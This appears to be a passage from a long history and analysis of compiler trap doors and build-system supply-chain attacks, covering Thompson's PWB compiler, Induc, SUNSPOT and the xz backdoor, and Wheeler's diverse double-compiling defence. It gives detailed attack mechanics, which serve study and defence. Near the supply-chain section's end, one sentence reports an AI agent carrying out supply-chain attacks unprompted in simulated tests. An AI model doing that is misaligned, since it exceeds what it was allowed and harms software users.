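The growth came from a mistake in Thompson's code. Each time the compiler copied itself, it added an extra zero byte to a piece of text, which Cox says must have been `nihstr`. The file would have grown by two bytes on every second compilation, rather than by one byte each time as Thompson remembers, because Sixth Edition binaries always had an even length. The compiler that PWB received was therefore not quite a fixed point, since its size would never have stabilized however often it was rebuilt.

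The code that Cox published does not have this mistake, and Thompson told Cox that he had not kept the faulty version. The June 1975 files may therefore be a corrected version that Thompson made after PWB noticed the growth. If so, they are good evidence of how the trap door worked but not an exact record of what ran on the PWB machine.

Thompson has said that PWB never worked out what had happened, or that he was not sure they did. Mashey's account is better evidence because he wrote it about seven years after the event, Linderman independently remembers the unexplained name, and the surviving code fits the story. That code has separate functions, `codenih` and `repronih`, whose names would have appeared in a listing of the binary. Both Mashey and Linderman thought PWB might never have found the trap door if Thompson had not written it as separate functions. Mashey also doubted that anyone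 would have understood it if Thompson had not left his files on the research machine.

### What the lecture left open

The August 1984 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, printed the lecture on three pages. Thompson wrote of "the actual bug I planted in the compiler", but did not mention PWB or say whether the compiler had ever left his own group. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify. He listed it in his references as "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to send him the details. The document was Karger and Schell's report, and 3OHA matches the reference to pages 51 and 52.

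Some people doubted that the compiler existed. A month before the lecture, Muuss wrote in *Need trojan horse info* (1983) that the story was "a clever ruse" to warn people of what was possible, and that building such a compiler would take too much effort for a joke. In January 2000, a member of a Unix history mailing list still asked whether anyone had independently established that it was more than a parable. The published code and the recollections from PWB have since confirmed that it did exist.

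The *back door* entry in Eric Raymond's Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, includes two unattributed reports that the altered `login` reached the research company BBN and that somebody used it to log in late at night at least once, as "kt". Thompson told Cox that it could not have reached BBN. Cox adds that the code accepts "codenih" only as the password for an existing account, whereas according to the Jargon File, Thompson could get in without an account.

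Cox concludes that the rumour is false. His technical argument is a little weaker than he suggests, because BBN could have had an account called "kt" and the surviving code is not exactly what PWB ran. But no named witness supports the rumour, and several people contradict it. Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had included the trap door, although he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency was then acquiring the system. Wilson (2000) had heard from Bell Labs insiders that no version with the trap door was shipped.

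In some retellings, Thompson also rigged a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, to hide the additions from anyone who inspected the binary. In the exchange that Wilson joined, Tim Shoppa suggested only that Thompson might have altered `od`, the Unix program for displaying the bytes of a file. The surviving code has patterns only for `login.c` and `cc.c`. Linderman's account also counts against the claim, since Wehr found the unexplained name with `nm`, an ordinary Unix tool for listing the names in a binary, which Thompson evidently had not rigged. A different version of the code could have targeted a disassembler, but there is no documentary evidence that one did.

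### Recognising source that nobody has written yet

Thompson had to base his patterns on the 1975 source, so the trap door lasts only as long as later versions still contain them. Muuss recognized this problem without having seen any code. He pointed out that computer centres sometimes changed the preprocessor and often changed `login`, and that such changes would probably break the trap door's method of finding its place.

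The matching in the published code is very fragile. An extra space in `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` prevents a match, so the next `login` is clean, although the compiler still carries the trap door. A change to the `av[4]` line or to `while(getline()) {` stops `codenih` from recognising the compiler, so the next compiler binary is clean too. A programmer tidying up the code could remove the trap door this way without ever knowing it was there.

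Changing only `fflush(obuf);` would probably have exposed the backdoor. `codenih` would already have added a call to itself to the new compiler, but `repronih` would not have added the text of the function. The linker would then fail to find `codenih` and report the name to the person doing the build.

Cox's Go version has a similar weakness. It looks for the opening words of the function `Parse` and then replaces one exact line inside it. If a developer changed that line, the altered compiler would still add the trap door's code to the new compiler, but nothing would call that code.

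An attacker could use looser patterns so that the backdoor survives more edits to the compiler's source. But a looser pattern is more likely to match some other program and damage it, which would draw attention to the compiler. No rule can be perfect, because no program can decide for every possible source text whether it is a compiler. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a self-copying program exists for any rule the attacker picks, even one that identifies compilers poorly.

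An attacker who alters a compiler once and then loses access has to guess how its source will change. But Thompson's group supplied PWB with new binaries as well as new source, so he could have updated the trap door's patterns with every delivery. Even so, by Ritchie's account the trap door lasted only several months.

### Whether source review is useless

Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny would protect anyone from using untrusted code.

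Cox's rebuild confirms the part of the claim about scrutiny, if scrutiny means only reading the source. The source files for the compiler and `login` were clean, so more careful reading would not have revealed that the password "codenih" still opened the root account.

The PWB episode shows that source code can still help reveal the attack when compared with the binary. On Mashey's account, someone saw a name in the binary and knew it did not belong because it was not in the source. This worked because Thompson had carelessly left the names in, and a more careful attacker would have removed them.

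Nobody can follow the advice to trust only their own code. Thompson said that he could equally have targeted an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and someone who writes a compiler alone still needs all of these. The subtitle of the printed lecture is more realistic, since it suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. But a user has no obvious way to check those people. Wheeler argues that everybody has to trust others, and that the important thing is being able to check what they supply.

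Muuss had asked for something similar in September 1983, when he ended his message with a "pop quiz" asking readers to design a set of tests proving that the preprocessor did not contain the trap door. No practical answer was available when Thompson gave his lecture, so his moral fairly described what a user could do at the time. Wheeler has since provided one with his test using a second compiler, so reading a compiler's source is worthwhile again.

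This only helps if somebody reads the source. Cox thinks attackers today have far easier options than Thompson's backdoor. Programmers routinely download and run source code that strangers published, and almost nobody checks it until something goes wrong.

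## Compiler and build-system attacks that have happened

Thompson's compiler at PWB is still the only well-documented case of a compiler trap door copying itself on somebody else's machine. Attackers have since tampered with many compilers and build tools, but usually in simpler ways. These are supply-chain attacks, which *Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines as the malicious alteration of trusted software before delivery.

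A compiler trap door differs from most supply-chain attacks in that its code is absent from the source that reviewers read, it acts through a build tool, and it reproduces through that tool. The table shows which of these properties each of the best-known cases has.

| Case | Absent from the source reviewers read? | Acts through a build tool? | Reproduces through that tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler at PWB (about 1975) | Yes | Yes, the C compiler | Yes |
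| Induc (2009) | Yes | Yes, a standard library file | Partly: infected programs alter other copies of Delphi |
| XcodeGhost (2015) | Yes | Yes, Apple's developer tools | No |
| ShadowHammer (2019) | Yes | Yes, the linker | No |
| Octopus Scanner (2020) | No, it is in the project's build files | Yes, the build script | Partly: infected projects and archives infect other machines |
| SUNSPOT (2020) | Yes, except during the build | Partly: it swaps a source file, and the compiler is unaltered | No |
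| xz (2024) | Partly: one line is missing from the repository | Yes, the build script | No |
| Shai-Hulud (2025) | Absent from the repository but present in the package | Partly: it runs during installation | No, it uses stolen credentials |

### Induc

Delphi is a programming environment for Windows, originally from Borland. Its compiler turns each source file (`.pas`) into a compiled unit (`.dcu`), and a linker joins the units into a program. According to the antivirus company Kaspersky, practically all Delphi projects use a unit called SysConst, which contains standard error messages such as "Division by zero". A virus that alters SysConst therefore gets into nearly every program a developer builds with Delphi.

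When someone runs a program infected with Induc, the virus checks whether the machine has Delphi 4, 5, 6 or 7. AjpdSoft's *Análisis forense sobre el virus Induc.A que infecta Delphi* (2010) explains what happens if it does:

1. Induc copies `SysConst.pas` to another folder and adds its own source code to the copy.
2. It keeps the existing `SysConst.dcu` as a backup.
3. It runs the Delphi compiler in a hidden window to make an infected `SysConst.dcu` from the altered copy.
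4. It deletes the altered copy and gives the infected unit the same dates as the old one.

A developer who opens the original `SysConst.pas` afterwards finds nothing wrong with it. But every program the developer compiles now contains Induc and will infect Delphi on any other machine where it runs.

Induc needs its own source code for step 1 and gets it in much the same way as Thompson's compiler. It stores its text in an array of 24 strings and writes them out twice, once in quotation marks as data and once as code. Inside the array, a dollar sign stands for a quotation mark. In *Win32/Induc.C*, an analysis from the antivirus company ESET, Lipovský (2011) thought Thompson's lecture had probably influenced the virus.

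Unlike Thompson's attack, Induc does not modify the compiler itself. If a developer deletes the infected unit and recompiles the clean `SysConst.pas`, the new unit is clean. Induc can return only if someone runs an infected program on the machine again, so it spreads between machines but not from one version of the compiler to the next.

Induc spread widely. Kaspersky's *A short history of Induc* reports that the virus was among the 70 most common malicious programs on its monitoring network the day after Kaspersky began detecting it. Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* reports that Sophos, another antivirus company, received over 3,000 different infected programs in about a day, including popular applications such as the AIMP media player and the QIP messaging program. Kaspersky also found Induc in Brazilian malware for stealing bank details, which had evidently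 been compiled with infected copies of Delphi.

QIP checks itself for tampering when it starts, by comparing its contents with a stored checksum. The check didn't detect Induc, because the virus was already in the program when QIP's developers calculated the checksum. Removing the virus made QIP fail the check.

Aleksandr Alekseev, a Russian programmer, identified the virus on 12 August 2009. Kaspersky claimed that it had gone undetected for more than a year, but the earliest infected files the company mentions date from November and December 2008, about nine months before Alekseev identified it. Even those dates are uncertain because Delphi doesn't record when it links a program.

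Alekseev found Induc because of a bug. EurekaLog's *Check your Delphi’s installation* (2009), apparently his own account, explains that infected programs crashed with "Runtime error 3" on machines with damaged Delphi settings, which uninstalling Delphi could cause. People asked about the error on a Russian programming forum, and some noticed that a certain application modified Delphi each time it ran, but nobody else investigated further. When Alekseev sent a sample to the antivirus company Symantec, it replied that the file contained "no malicious code".

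Symantec was right in a way, since the original Induc only copied itself. Kaspersky doubted that criminals would adopt the method and said that any useful payload would have led to earlier detection. Two years later, Lipovský described a version that downloaded a password-stealing program and also infected programs on USB sticks.

### Altered copies of ordinary tools

Xcode is Apple's set of tools for building iPhone apps. Developers in China often downloaded it from local file-sharing sites because this was faster. According to Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, attackers posted an altered copy on such sites and worked to make it the top Chinese-language search result for "Xcode download". The altered copy added malicious code to every app it built. Researchers discovered it in 2015 and named it XcodeGhost. Wheeler lists WeChat and Angry Birds 2 among the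 affected apps and cites an estimate by the security company FireEye that there were more than 4,000.

The app developers' source code was clean, so reviewing it more carefully would not have helped them. But XcodeGhost could not reproduce itself. App developers use Xcode without compiling it, and installing a fresh copy from Apple removed the alteration.

ShadowHammer is Kaspersky's name for an attack campaign it discovered in January 2019, best known for compromising the update program that ASUS supplied with its computers. The attackers also targeted at least three game companies, using an altered linker from Microsoft's Visual Studio. According to Kaspersky, as quoted by Tripwire, the linker loaded a malicious component that watched for attempts to open a common C++ library and substituted a different library file, which the linker then built into the game. The attackers did not have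 to change the game's source code or the genuine library on disk. Because Microsoft builds the linker, the altered copy at a game company could not pass its change on to later versions of the linker.

The Octopus Scanner malware comes closer to reproducing itself. In March 2020, a security researcher told GitHub that some projects hosted on its site contained malware that their owners didn't know about. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* describes 26 such projects, all of which used NetBeans, a programming environment for Java. The malware puts a file called `cache.dat` in each project and changes the build script to run it. When someone builds the project, `cache.dat` adds malicious code to the compiled program. The malware also infects the other Java archives it finds in the project, including libraries the program depends on.

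Most versions could spread when someone built a copy of an infected project or ran a program built from it. GitHub first planned to delete `cache.dat` and repair the build scripts, but this would have left the infected archives in place. Nico Waisman, head of GitHub's security research team, told The Daily Swig that there was no evidence anyone had targeted the 26 projects, which suggests the malware reached them simply by spreading.

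A reviewer could have found Octopus Scanner, since both `cache.dat` and the altered build script were in the repository, but few people read such files. The earliest sample contains files from March 2018, so the malware had probably existed for about two years before GitHub heard of it. GitHub thought there might also be versions for more popular build systems, which "may be spreading unnoticed".

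### SUNSPOT at SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software for monitoring computer networks. Attackers first entered the company's network on 4 September 2019, according to The Hacker News (2021). They later installed a program called SUNSPOT on a server that built Orion. CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated the break-in, dates the copy it examined to 20 February 2020 in its analysis, *SUNSPOT*.

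SUNSPOT inserted a backdoor called SUNBURST into Orion without altering the compiler:

1. Once a second, it looked for a running copy of MsBuild, the Microsoft program that manages the build.
2. It read MsBuild's memory to find out whether the project was Orion.
3. If so, it compared the source file `InventoryManager.cs` with a stored hash, a short number calculated from the contents of the version the attackers expected.
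4. If the hash matched, it saved a copy of the file and replaced the original with a version that contained SUNBURST.
5. When MsBuild finished, it restored the original file.

The compiler correctly translated the source it received, but the binary did not match the source that SolarWinds developers had reviewed, because the altered file existed only during the build. A developer who opened `InventoryManager.cs` before or after the build would have seen nothing unusual.

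The attackers took care not to break the build, since a failed build would have prompted developers to investigate. They wrapped their additions in instructions that disabled compiler warnings. They also gave SUNSPOT a stop signal so they could shut it down without leaving a half-replaced file behind. Their encryption key also appears in several popular video games. CrowdStrike suspects they chose it so that antivirus companies could not search for it without flagging the games as well.

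The hash check made SUNSPOT even more fragile than Thompson's compiler, which tolerated any edit that left its four chosen lines intact. If a SolarWinds developer had changed a single character in `InventoryManager.cs`, the hash would not have matched and the next build would have been clean. The attackers would then have needed to install an updated SUNSPOT, which they could do as long as they kept their access.

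SUNSPOT also did not need to reproduce itself, because Windows restarted it whenever the server started. The drawback for the attackers was that a build from the same source on a different machine would have been clean. If the build was reproducible, comparing that clean build with the official release could have exposed SUNBURST.

SolarWinds distributed SUNBURST to its customers in updates to Orion. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers seem to have been interested in only a few hundred of these customers, to whom they sent further malware.

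### The xz backdoor

The people behind the xz backdoor were able to add it without breaking into anything. xz is a compression program that most Linux systems include, and other programs use its library, liblzma. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for over two years and eventually became a maintainer, with authority to change the code and publish releases.

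Linux distributions often build a program from a release archive instead of the project's repository. The two should have essentially the same source, but the archives for xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a build script with an extra line. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported this in March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a post to a security mailing list. He explained that the line started a hidden script, which extracted the rest of the backdoor from two compressed files. These were in the public repository, where they looked like sample data for testing xz. One had "corrupt" in its name, which gave reviewers a reason not to worry if its contents made no sense.

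The script continued only if someone was building a Debian or RPM package on a 64-bit PC running Linux, with GCC and the GNU linker. It then changed the build instructions so that ready-made machine code went into liblzma. A person who compiled xz in the ordinary way to investigate a problem would have got a clean library.

The target was OpenSSH, which many servers use for remote logins. OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to use a library that does. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could hide commands in a login attempt, and the server would run them. Cox compares this with the trap door in the Multics supervisor, which also did nothing unless it received an extremely unlikely input.

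Freund was not looking for a backdoor when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. In his test, a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the altered library and 0.299 seconds without it. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier describes the discovery as more or less an accident, made weeks before the altered versions would have become part of Debian and Red Hat Linux.

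Rebuilding the library from the release archive would not have revealed the attack, because the archive contained the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra line, but a reviewer would still have had to work out what it did.

As a maintainer, Jia Tan could also repair the backdoor. Version 5.6.1 included changes to stop the errors that the backdoor had caused in 5.6.0.

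### Worms that spread through stolen credentials

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, reproduced without using a compiler. It spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, which are codes that let a program use someone's account. If the script found a token for publishing on npm, it used the token to release infected versions of the developer's other packages. Another version of the worm followed in November 2025.

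Malware that copies itself using developers' credentials spreads fast, because one developer may maintain dozens of packages and thousands of others may install them automatically. But each copy needs a valid token and a new public release. Package registries can revoke the tokens and remove the releases, and anyone can unpack an infected package and find the malicious script.

A compiler trap door spreads much more slowly, since it copies itself only when someone builds a new compiler. But it needs no password or network connection, so cancelling every developer's credentials would not remove it.

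Supply-chain attacks may not always need a human attacker. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had carried out such attacks in simulated tests without being asked.

### Why full cases are so rare

Compiler trap doors may be rare because attackers have easier options. In 2009, Kaspersky wrote that there were "plenty of simpler ways to conduct attacks" than Induc's. SolarWinds and xz are stronger evidence, because those attackers were skilled and patient. The SolarWinds attackers controlled a server where a compiler ran, but they replaced a source file instead of altering the compiler. Jia Tan spent two years gaining influence over xz, which is a compression library rather than a compiler.

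Self-reproduction would also have been of little use at SolarWinds. A compiler trap door reproduces only where someone compiles the compiler, and few companies do that. SolarWinds built Orion with Microsoft's tools. An altered copy of Microsoft's compiler would have inserted backdoors into Orion, but it would have disappeared when SolarWinds installed the next version from Microsoft. To benefit from self-reproduction, the attackers would have had to get into Microsoft's build process or another compiler supplier.

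The other explanation is that successful attacks go unnoticed. Mistakes exposed Induc (a crash), the xz backdoor (a half-second delay) and Thompson's compiler at PWB (an unexplained name in a binary). Better-made versions might have gone unnoticed for much longer, especially a compiler trap door, which also survives a rebuild.

At least one person has reported encountering a self-reproducing compiler trap door. Wheeler quotes Mike Stute, who says he spent 15 days trying to remove unwanted messages from a program before he realised that the compiler was inserting them. Recompiling the compiler from source didn't help, because a former graduate student had altered it to reinsert the code. Stute adds that the compiler also put a backdoor into the login program, which finally got the attention of the university's computing centre.

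If this is true, the compiler did everything that Thompson's did. But the story is best treated as an unverified anecdote. The passage that Wheeler quotes gives no date, does not name the university or the student, and includes no code or account from a second witness. It also closely resembles Thompson's lecture, down to the login program.

Compiler trap doors seem to be scarce mostly because attackers have easier options. If attackers used them often, some would make mistakes, as the attackers behind Induc and the xz backdoor did, and at least a few botched examples should have surfaced since 1975. A small number of careful attacks on widely used compilers could still have gone unnoticed. Hardly anyone has tested a compiler binary in a way that would reveal a trap door, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that any particular compiler is clean.

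## Diverse double-compiling: the procedure, the proof and its assumptions

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests a compiler binary for a trap door using the compiler's source code and a second compiler. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a very short mailing-list post in November 1998, inspired by an exercise for finding compiler defects in a 1970 book. Others repeated it online, just as briefly. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), originally presented at a conference in December 2005, named the method, worked it out in detail and reported the first public demonstration. The paper covers only self-parented compilers, whose parent compiler came from the same source code as they did. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation covers compilers with any parent, adds formal proofs and applies the method to four compilers.

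The idea of using a second compiler is older than DDC. In November 1984, three months after Thompson's lecture appeared in print, Steve Draper recommended writing a "paraphrase" of the compiler and compiling twice to get a binary without the trap door. This gives the user a clean replacement, but it doesn't show whether the old binary was altered. Wheeler points out that neither Draper nor John McDermott, who expanded on the proposal in 1988, noted that the result could be bit-for-bit identical to the original binary. DDC depends on this because comparing bits is much easier than comparing behaviour.

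### The procedure

In the dissertation's notation, *s* stands for source code and *c* for a compiler binary:

- cA is the binary under test, which may contain a trap door.
- sA is the source code that cA supposedly came from.
- sP is the source code of cA's parent compiler.
- cT is the trusted compiler.

If someone used version 4 of a compiler to build version 5, then sP is the source of version 4 and sA is the source of version 5. Writing compile(*s*, *x*) for the binary that compiler *x* produces from source *s*, the test has three steps:

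1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = compile(sP, cT).
2. Compile the source under test with the result: stage2 = compile(sA, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

If they match and certain assumptions hold, cA corresponds to sA. None of these steps runs cA, so a trap door in it cannot act.

Wheeler recommends first doing a regeneration check, in which the tester repeats the process that supposedly produced cA to see whether it yields the same bits. He compares this to the control in an experiment. If the ordinary process gives different bits each time, or if the supplier has not recorded a setting that affects the result, DDC will not reproduce cA either. An altered compiler can still pass this check if, like Thompson's, it reproduces itself from clean source.

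### Why compile twice

Two different compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source, and DDC does not require them to. Wheeler lists the belief that it does as the first misconception on his web page about the method, and complains that people do not seem to absorb his explanations.

Suppose the source of a self-parented compiler, for which sP and sA are the same, contains a rule that makes programs faster by replacing multiplication of a number by two with adding the number to itself. The trusted compiler has no such rule, so stage1 will contain multiplications where cA contains additions. Comparing stage1 with cA at this point would show differences even if both compilers were clean.

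But stage1 is a working translation of the compiler's source, so it applies the rule to whatever it compiles. When it compiles sA, it replaces the multiplications with additions, just as cA would. The source determines what stage1 produces, even though the trusted compiler generated stage1's own machine code. The trusted compiler can even generate code for a different processor. If sA is the source of a compiler for ordinary PCs and cT produces code for the Motorola 68000, then stage1 runs only on a 68000 machine but produces a binary for a PC.

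DDC also avoids the problem of the two fixed points. Rebuilding a compiler with itself cannot show whether it is clean or altered, so DDC starts with a compiler from outside that line of descent.

### Four cases and a false alarm

Let K be the clean binary of a self-parented compiler and M a version with a trap door like Thompson's. Each reproduces itself when it compiles the clean source sA. The table shows what happens when cA is K or M and the trusted compiler is clean or altered.

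| Case | cA | Stage2 | Do stage2 and cA match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compilers clean | K | K | Yes | Correct pass |
| Only cA altered | M | K | No | Correct alarm |
| Unrelated backdoors, and the one in cT ignores sA | M | K | No | Correct alarm |
| Unrelated backdoors, and the one in cT alters sA's translation | M | Neither K nor M | No | Correct alarm |
| Same trap door in both | M | M | Yes | Wrong pass |
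| Both clean, parent not deterministic | K | Varies | Usually not | False alarm |

In all six cases, stage1 will normally differ from cA because a different compiler produced it. Regeneration succeeds in the first five cases and usually fails in the sixth.

When only cA is altered, the trusted compiler translates the clean source faithfully and stage1 does the same, producing K. The tester sees that K and M differ and can examine the differences to find out why.

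The test still works if the trusted compiler has an unrelated backdoor. If the backdoor only adds a password to a mail program, it does nothing when compiling a compiler, so stage1 is clean and stage2 is K. If it does affect the compiler's source, stage2 contains a different alteration from the one in M and still doesn't match M. But such a trusted compiler would also cause a false alarm when cA is clean.

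The test fails to detect M only if cT makes a stage1 that produces exactly M from the clean source. Like Thompson's compiler, M adds text to the source in memory before translating it. If an attacker made the trusted compiler add the same text, stage1 would behave like M, although its machine code would look different. When stage1 compiled the clean source, it would add the text again, translate the result by the tested compiler's rules and produce M. The two compilers can differ, but their additions must have identical effects.

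The false alarm comes from a parent that can produce different binaries from the same source. A compiler might, for example, choose between two equally good instructions at random, or sort part of its output by memory addresses that change from run to run. Wheeler cites a report that some versions of the Java compiler javac did the latter. One run then produces K and another produces a different but equally clean binary. A tester can often prevent this by fixing the starting value of the random number generator, as GCC allows. The trusted compiler, however, may produce a different stage1 every time, provided that each one does what the source specifies.

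A trap door that acts at random does not escape the test. Suppose one of cA's ancestors tampers with only some of its output. The bits of cA are fixed before anyone tests it, so it will fail to match if it was tampered with and match otherwise.

### The three proofs

The 2005 paper justified DDC informally. For the dissertation, Wheeler set out to write one formal proof and found that he needed three. Proof 1 establishes that a match means something:

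```
(stage2 = cA) -> exactly_correspond(cA, sA, lsA, eArun)
```

The arrow means "implies", lsA is the language of the source, and eArun is the environment in which cA is supposed to run, including the processor and operating system. In words, if stage2 and cA have the same bits, then cA does what sA specifies and nothing else.

A test that never produced a match would be useless, however. Proof 2 establishes that an honest compiler passes:

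```
cA = stage2
```

This holds if cA really came from sA by way of an honest parent compiler, cP. Proof 3 covers the common situation in which an earlier compiler, cGP (for "grandparent"), built that parent. It shows that the parent was honest in the required sense:

```
exactly_correspond(cP, sP, lsP, eA)
```

Here lsP is the language of sP, and eA is the environment in which the parent ran when it built cA. The table lists every assumption but omits the details of languages and environments.

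| Assumption | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cT accurately translates sP | Yes | Yes | |
| Any accurate translation of sP is a compiler that accurately translates sA | Yes | | |
| stage1 = compile(sP, cT) | Yes | Yes | |
| stage2 = compile(sA, stage1) | Yes | Yes | |
| If a compiler accurately translates a source, the resulting binary exactly corresponds to that source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
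| cA = compile(sA, cP) | | Yes | |
| cP exactly corresponds to sP | | Yes | This is the conclusion |
| sP is portable and deterministic when used to compile sA | | Yes | |
| Two binaries that correspond to the same portable and deterministic source give the same output for the same input | | Yes | |
| Compiling means running the compiler on the source and keeping only the binary it produces | | Yes | |
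| cP = compile(sP, cGP) | | | Yes |
| cGP accurately translates sP | | | Yes |

The argument of Proof 1 is short:

1. The trusted compiler accurately translates sP.
2. Stage1 is the result, so stage1 accurately translates sA.
3. Stage2 is the result of that, so stage2 exactly corresponds to sA.
4. If cA has the same bits as stage2, then cA exactly corresponds to sA too.

Proof 1 does not depend on where cA came from or on whether any compiler is deterministic. Even if the supplier lied about how it built cA, a match would still show that cA corresponds to its source. Stage2 corresponds to sA whether or not it matches cA, so a tester who gets a mismatch still has a clean binary of the same compiler, provided that the assumptions of Proof 1 hold and the source itself is harmless.

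Proof 2 needs more assumptions because it compares the results of two separate chains of compilation. Stage1 and the parent cP both correspond to sP, although their bits may differ. Each compiles sA, and because sP is portable and deterministic, their outputs, stage2 and cA, must be identical.

"Portable" here means that the source gives the same result in all the environments involved, and a program can be portable for some inputs but not others. Wheeler's example is a C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. Any two correct compilers will produce programs that turn 5 into 6. But the C standard guarantees only 16 bits for the type of number in his program, so the two programs may print different results for 2,147,483,648. The only input that matters for DDC is the source code sA, so the parent may contain non-portable features as long as they don't affect the translation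 of sA.

All three proofs also require a benign environment. For example, if the operating system interferes with the first compilation, the assumption that cT accurately translates sP is false. The tester needs exact copies of cA and the source code, and a comparison program that correctly reports whether two files match.

If stage2 and cA differ, at least one assumption of Proof 2 must be false, but the proof is not enough to tell which. Somebody may have planted a trap door in the parent or replaced cA after compilation, or the parent may not be deterministic. A mismatch also doesn't prove that cA behaves differently from its source. Adding instructions that do nothing, for example, would change cA's bits but not its behaviour.

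### How software checked the proofs

Wheeler first wrote his proofs by hand. They did not allow for compilations in different environments, and he found the bookkeeping so laborious when he tried to add this that he looked for a tool. He tried PVS, a system for writing proofs interactively, but it still required a lot of manual work. For the final versions he used three related programs:

- Prover9 searches for a proof automatically. It assumes that the desired conclusion is false and looks for a contradiction. The proofs it found have 19, 30 and 10 lines.
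- Ivy checks each step of a finished proof and cannot create proofs of its own. Its developers had proved with another system, ACL2, that its checking is sound.
- Mace4 looks for an example in which all the assumptions are true at once. It found one for each proof, so the assumptions do not contradict one another. This matters because anything at all follows from contradictory assumptions.

Colleagues and the dissertation committee also reviewed the proofs. There is little reason to doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, especially since the argument of Proof 1 fits into four lines. No theorem prover can settle whether the assumptions are true of a particular compiler on a particular machine. The most important assumption is that cT accurately translates sP.

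### Moving trust to a second compiler

A sceptic could object that DDC only replaces trust in one compiler with trust in another. The tester could also check cT with DDC, but this requires another trusted compiler. Wheeler acknowledges that the process must end in a final compiler or loop, and that the tester then needs some other reason for confidence.

He replies that cT checks cA without replacing it, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to alter both. If a developer instead built every new version with cT and never compared the results, an attacker would need to alter only cT, and trust would simply have moved from cA to cT.

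DDC also requires much less of cT than ordinary use would. Wheeler calls a compiler trusted if there is justified confidence that it has no triggers or payloads that would affect the test. cT can have many bugs and backdoors as long as it translates sP accurately, and it can be slow, expensive or too limited for everyday work. This makes it practical to write a small compiler just for testing, which the defender can keep secret or choose after the attacker has acted.

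A match cannot prove cA clean to someone who has no grounds for confidence in cT. But it is easier to justify confidence that a compiler handles one particular source correctly than that it never misbehaves. Wheeler writes that passing the test with an unproven compiler is not a mathematical proof, but "more like a legal one". Further tests with other compilers can add evidence.

### When two compilers share a flaw

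How much each further test adds depends on whether the compilers could fail together. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that cA contains a trap door, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that cT contains the matching one. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that the test will wrongly pass an altered compiler one time in a million. The correct formula is:

P(both altered) = P(cA altered) × P(cT altered, given that cA is altered)

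The last term equals 1 in 1,000 only if the two events are independent. If an attacker who gets into one compiler also puts the matching trap door into the second compiler half the time, the probability that both are compromised is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the 1 in 1,000,000 calculated by assuming independence. Adding ten more compilers from the same compromised server might hardly reduce the probability.

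Experimental evidence suggests that independently written programs do not fail independently. In N-version programming, several developers write programs to the same specification, and the system takes the majority's answer when the programs disagree. Wheeler describes an experiment published in 1986 by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who gave such programs one million test inputs, equivalent to about 20 years of operation. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. A difficult part of the specification, for instance, could mislead several programmers.

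Wheeler discussed Knight and Leveson's experiment in his dissertation after a committee member asked how DDC related to N-version programming. He gives two main reasons why the result does not invalidate DDC. First, Knight and Leveson studied accidental errors, and someone is unlikely to write a self-reproducing trap door by accident, let alone the same one twice. Second, they tested programs on a wide range of inputs, whereas in DDC the compilers only have to handle sP and sA. He accepts that the result applies if both compilers happen to mistranslate that source code in the same way. DDC could then miss an ordinary bug, but its purpose is to detect deliberate attacks.

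This is a good answer to the worry about accidents. But neither it nor the experiment shows whether deliberate attacks on two compilers are independent, and one attacker could target both. The case against a shared trap door therefore depends on how different the compilers and their histories are, and Wheeler suggests four ways to increase that difference.

The trusted compiler should be a separate implementation that shares little or no code with the compiler under test. Ideally, no version of cA or its parent ever compiled any version of cT. Otherwise an altered ancestor of cA could have put its trap door into cT, and the two compilers would share a flaw even if their source code were completely different. Wheeler thinks such an attack would be difficult, since developers usually start compiling a new compiler with itself very early, when an attacker may not know that it exists.

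The tester can also use an old compiler, because a binary from before anyone wrote cA is unlikely to recognise cA's source. This works only if the binary really is that old, so Wheeler recommends protected copies of the original disks or tapes, or several independently kept copies that the tester can compare. An old version of cA is a weaker choice because both versions may descend from an altered ancestor.

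Running the test on a different processor and operating system protects against a trap door in the environment or one that works only on a certain type of machine. An emulator, a program that imitates another computer, gives some of the same protection. Wheeler advises running nothing else on the machine during the test and limiting or removing its network access.

Finally, the tester can change the source code's text without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables or reordering statements where the order doesn't matter. A hidden trigger is then less likely to match it. Even adding spaces helps a little, but Wheeler warns that such trivial changes are usually not enough on their own, since an attacker can write a less fragile trigger than Thompson's.

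### How an attacker could defeat the test

To defeat DDC, an attacker has to make one of the assumptions false without the tester noticing. Wheeler's dissertation describes several ways to do this:

- The attacker takes control of the test and replaces stage2 with a copy of cA. The files then match whatever the compilers did.
- The operating system runs an altered compiler but supplies a clean one when the tester copies the file. The tester can counter this by shutting the system down and reading the disk from another machine.
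- The disk holds a clean compiler, but the system alters or replaces it when someone runs it. Reading the disk from another machine does not help here. The tester can instead treat the operating system as part of the "compiler" and test it as well, which requires its source code.
- The attacker puts a matching trap door into the trusted compiler or its environment.

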